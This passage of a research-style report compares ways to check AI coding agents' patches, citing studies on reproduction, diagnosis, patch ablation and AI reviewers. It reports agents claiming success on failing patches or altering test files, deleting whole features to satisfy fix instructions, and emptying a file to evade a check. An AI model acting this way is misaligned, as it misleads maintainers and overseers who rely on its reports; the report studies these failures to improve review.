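The procedure has to prevent the agent from running the program and copying the results. One way is to have a second model make the predictions from the written diagnosis, without access to the code. The second model could tell "45" from "45s" only if the diagnosis explained which settings the loader can read. The lab should choose the settings after the agent has submitted its diagnosis, and include both failing and working ones. If half of them fail, guessing would get about half right, so the reward should start above that level.

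The agent could also add a check on the patch by predicting what the scheduler and the retry module will do with "45" after its change. If it submits Patch A and predicts that both modules will work, the prediction is wrong, because the retry module still crashes. If it correctly predicts the crash, it has told the reviewer that the repair is incomplete. Neither check requires anyone to specify the correct output in advance.

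None of the three systems scores diagnoses this way, and the method has limits. Many failures depend on timing, large data files or outside services, and a lab can't easily produce similar inputs for them. Accurate predictions also don't determine which code should change. An agent could predict every crash correctly and still be wrong about whether the scheduler should accept None, because that depends on what the maintainers intended.

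## How to check a fix before it is merged

When a lab trains an agent on old bugs, it can compare each patch with the maintainers' fix. A maintainer who receives a patch for a new bug has no such fix and no hidden tests, only the old program, the patched program and any documentation of the intended behaviour. For the settings bug, these are enough to distinguish Patch A, which makes the scheduler treat a missing time limit as 0, from Patch B, which makes the loader read "30" as 30 seconds.

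### Five checks on the settings bug

1. Reproduce the failure on the old code. The script should start from a settings file containing "30", as the user did, and expect the documented result, a deadline of 130 for a job that starts at second 100.
2. State the cause as a claim that an experiment could prove wrong, such as "The loader returns None for any number without a unit", and test what it predicts.
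3. Look at the program's state just after the supposed cause, here by printing what load_timeout("30") returns.
4. Try similar inputs, and run the other code that uses the same value.
5. Remove each part of the patch in turn and rerun the tests.

| Check | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for "30" (should be 130) | 100 | 130 |
| Result of load_timeout("30") (should be 30) | None | 30 |
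| Deadline for "45" (should be 145) | 100 | 145 |
| Deadline for "0" (should be 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Deadline for "1.5" (documentation unclear) | 100 | crashes |
| Retry pause for "30" (should be 3) | crashes | 3 |
| "30" with the patch removed again | crashes | crashes |

Patch A gets "0" right only by accident, so it helps to choose inputs whose correct answers differ from any default the patch might supply. The checks also show that Patch B still loads "1.5" as None, because its isdigit test accepts only whole numbers. The documentation doesn't specify whether decimals count as numbers. The loader can't read "1.5s" either, which suggests that only whole numbers are intended, but the maintainers should confirm this.

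No published study appears to have tested these five checks together. There is some evidence on most of them individually, but it is mixed.

### Reproducing the failure

Reproducing a reported bug first shows whether there is anything to fix. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built the FixedBench benchmark from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave agents the original bug report after applying the maintainers' fix, so the right response was to leave the program alone. Across five models, the agents changed the code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation.

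The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, and if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

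Telling agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instruction also allowed them to stop. Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both reproduction prompts (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but with the shorter prompt it often edited the code anyway.

Allowing agents to stop can make them more likely to leave a partly fixed bug as it is. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues left a weaker model's incorrect patch in the code of 150 tasks. Given only the bug report, Sonnet changed nothing in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instructions also allowed them to stop, they changed nothing in 81.3% and 93.6%. With or without that permission, the two models repaired at most 9% of these bugs, compared with about a quarter of the same bugs when the incorrect patch wasn't there.

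The settings project would be in a similar position after Patch A was merged. An agent that reran the user's example would see no crash and might report that the bug was gone, but a script that expects a deadline of 130 would still fail.

Agents seldom leave behind a test that they saw fail before the fix and pass afterwards. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied thousands of successful agent patches and found that only 8.7% of those that edited tests had such a test, though this figure misses reproduction scripts that agents deleted before submitting. A test written after the fix may only confirm what the patch already does. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the median test from the untrained model contained no assertion, so it didn't compare any result with an expected value.

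The same study ran each reproduction script with and without the patch, and gave no credit to a script that passed both times. A search guided partly by this rule solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts per bug, and took about half as many steps. The search also varied where and how the agent attempted the repair, so the rule explains only part of the gain. Asking an agent to check its own patch again achieved little, since 78 to 85% of those checks changed no code.

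### Demonstrating the diagnosis

A stricter rule requires the agent to prove its diagnosis before it may edit the code. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to one of three agents in a system for repairing security bugs. The agent knows which function is vulnerable but has no description of the flaw and no working exploit. It traces how an attacker's input could reach the function, then writes a test and revises it until the test shows the suspected violation. After that, it repairs the code and reruns the test.

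The other two agents study the structure of the code and what its developers intended. Separate models then combine the three agents' findings and patches. Tran and colleagues tested several arrangements on 169 bugs in Python, JavaScript and Go:

| Arrangement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single agent | 32.5% | 57.4% |
| Agent that must demonstrate the flaw first | 33.7% | 58.0% |
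| One agent with all three methods | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Three agents, findings combined | 39.6% | 71.6% |

The demonstration rule alone added two repairs with one model and one with the other. The gain was probably small because the agent writes the test from its own diagnosis, so an agent with the wrong diagnosis can demonstrate and fix a different problem. The combined system did much better, though it made many more model calls than the plain agent. Tran and colleagues counted a patch as successful if it stopped the benchmark's exploit and passed the project's unit tests, so the rule might have made some passing patches more thorough without changing these scores.

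Assigning diagnosis to a separate agent has produced inconsistent results. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In the multi-agent design, one agent explains the root cause, tying the explanation to specific code, and makes no edits. Other agents gather code, plan the change, write the patch and test it.

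With GPT-5, this design repaired 13 of the 19 bugs and a single agent repaired 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design repaired 8 and the single agent repaired 13. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired 16 with the same Sonnet model. The designs differed in much more than the diagnosis. Every system also received the code change that had introduced the bug, which made the cause easier to find than it usually is.

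Claude Code also reported success on all 19 tasks. Xu, Sheng and colleagues ran the full tests themselves and found that three of its patches failed or had altered the test files. In one failure, the agent was fixing an infinite loop in the server software ZooKeeper and decided that its first change was sufficient before trying every input that triggered the loop. The person or program that decides whether to merge should therefore rerun the checks instead of relying on the agent's summary.

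A written claim is still useful because a reviewer can correct it. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces defects in unsuccessful patches back to false statements in the agent's reasoning. To test whether a statement caused a defect, the researchers replay the attempt until just before submission, correct the statement in a message, ask the agent to revise its patch, and check whether the defect is gone. A maintainer who receives Patch A could similarly reply that load_timeout should never return None for "30".

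### Following the value

Printing the loader's return value takes one line of code and can expose symptom patches that no test of outward behaviour would catch. In the variant described earlier, where each module converts the loader's text to a number itself, the printed value would still be text.

An agent can also work through the patched code without running it. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that audits a patch by simulating, for each requirement, what the new code does with specific inputs. The researchers removed this kind of reasoning from every stage and then restored it one stage at a time, on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The success rate was 53% without it, 56% when the agent used it to find the bug, 58% when it also used it for the repair, and 61% with the audit added. The full system reached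 68%. These figures count patches that passed the benchmark's tests, so they don't measure how many symptom patches the audit caught. If the code can run, printing the real value avoids the risk of the model simulating it wrongly.

Of the five checks, testing similar inputs has the strongest evidence, since it exposed faults in about a fifth of the PatchBench patches that had stopped the original crash. A maintainer without a reference patch can still run related inputs that should never cause a crash, but needs the documentation to work out what most others should return. Searching the project for callers of the repaired function and for the variable that stores its result is usually enough to find other code that uses the value. In the settings project, this search leads to the retry module, which Patch A leaves broken.

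### Removing each part of the patch

Goel and colleagues ran this last check on 7,660 patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. Eighteen models wrote the patches using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of the patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger tasks. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

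In the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches, an average of 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% in the maintainers' patches. On DeepSWE, the figures were 20% and 21%. The agents' patches were longer than the maintainers' on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because the agents added tests and documentation. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and very little was left over from debugging.

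A model wrote small scripts to compare each program with and without an unneeded block, and behaviour differed for 89% of the blocks it checked. For 36%, the maintainers' patch behaved like the version with the block, so the agent had probably handled a case that the tests missed. For 45%, the patch behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had probably changed something that nobody had asked it to change.

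If blocks that match the maintainers' behaviour count as needed, the unneeded share falls to about 7% for agents and 3% for maintainers, which reverses the comparison. But this standard favours the maintainers, because their own patch is the reference.

An unneeded block is therefore worth a question before anyone deletes it. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up patches without the benchmark's hidden tests:

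| Method | Unneeded blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model justifies each change and drops what it can't justify | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| A program removes every block that the agent's and project's tests don't need | 67% | 46% | 89% |

A needed block can still be a symptom patch, because "needed" means only that some test fails without it. Removing "or 0" from Patch A brings the crash back, so Patch A gets the same perfect score as Patch B. Any guard that by itself stops the tested failure will pass this check.

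Removing one block at a time and rerunning the tests can also mislead when a patch contains both the guard and the loader change. If the tests check only for the crash, they still pass when either change is removed, because the other is enough to stop the crash. Each change then looks unnecessary, although removing both would bring the crash back. Adding a test that expects a deadline of 130 shows that only the loader change is needed.

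Reviewers can't identify a symptom patch by its unrelated edits either. Human reviewers in the study by Wang and colleagues found unrelated edits in 65 of 248 root-cause fixes (26%) and 11 of 57 symptom patches (19%). Removing unneeded code makes a patch easier to review and less likely to cause side effects, but reviewers need the other checks to tell whether it repairs the defect.

### Telling an agent to fix the root cause

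Developers often put the goal in the agent's instructions. OpenAI prompts its Codex agent to "cover the root cause or core ask, not just a symptom". The prompt also forbids catching errors too broadly or silently substituting default values, which would rule out Patch A's "or 0".

There is little evidence on whether such sentences work. PatchBench's agents wrote many symptom patches despite such a request, but the researchers didn't test the agents without it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tested its root-cause prompt and seven others, and for 305 of 500 bugs, at least one of the eight led to a successful patch. This shows that different prompts help agents fix different bugs, but not whether the root-cause prompt works better than the others.

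Experiments with other instructions suggest that the wording matters and that agents may follow it too literally. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which asking for minimal patches barely helped. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix any problems that a pull request introduced. Deleting the whole new feature satisfies this instruction because it also removes the problem. Anthropic's Fable model did this in 44 of 125 runs (35%), and its Sonnet model did so in 31.

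An automatic check that reported such deletions to the agent raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, and by 21 for Sonnet. But in six runs the agent received the report and still didn't restore the feature, and in another it emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the check didn't cover.

FixedBench's results suggest that an instruction works better when it defines what counts as success. For the settings bug, a maintainer could ask the agent to report what `load_timeout("30")` returns before and after the patch. That report is easier to verify than a promise to address the root cause.

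### How well reviewers catch bad patches

Many teams now have a second model review each patch before a merge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project, run code and write tests, but they did not see the official fix or the stricter tests.

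| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

These reviewers seldom rejected good patches, so a rejection deserves attention. An approval is weaker evidence. If 83% of incoming patches are correct, which is about the rate for Django patches that pass the benchmark, 91% of those accepted under the best setting would be correct.

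The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, another model judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. The reviewers did best on the six patches that clearly didn't meet the report's requirements, but that is too few for a reliable rate. The study also didn't separate patches that only fixed symptoms from other wrong patches.

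A reviewer can correctly reject a patch and still misunderstand the bug. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in 95 to 100% of the cases examined but identified the type of bug in only 58 to 71%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem to do better, since the Claude reviewers named the defect that the stricter test had exposed in most of their rejections.

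Judge models look more accurate when they can see a reference patch. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of crashes in operating-system kernels, checked its judge against people's comparisons of agents' patches with the developers' fixes for 79 bugs. The judge agreed with the people about 90% of the time. A new bug has no developers' fix to compare against, so a judge would probably agree with people less often. Among the patches that stopped the crash without matching the developers' fix, a common kind made the function return before it reached the check that reported the error.

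For human reviewers, the closest available measure is how often they agree. The security researchers who labelled patches for Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed, even though their task was to look for symptom patches. A maintainer with many pull requests to review may not think to ask where the None came from, so it would help if the agent had to include the output of the five checks with its patch.
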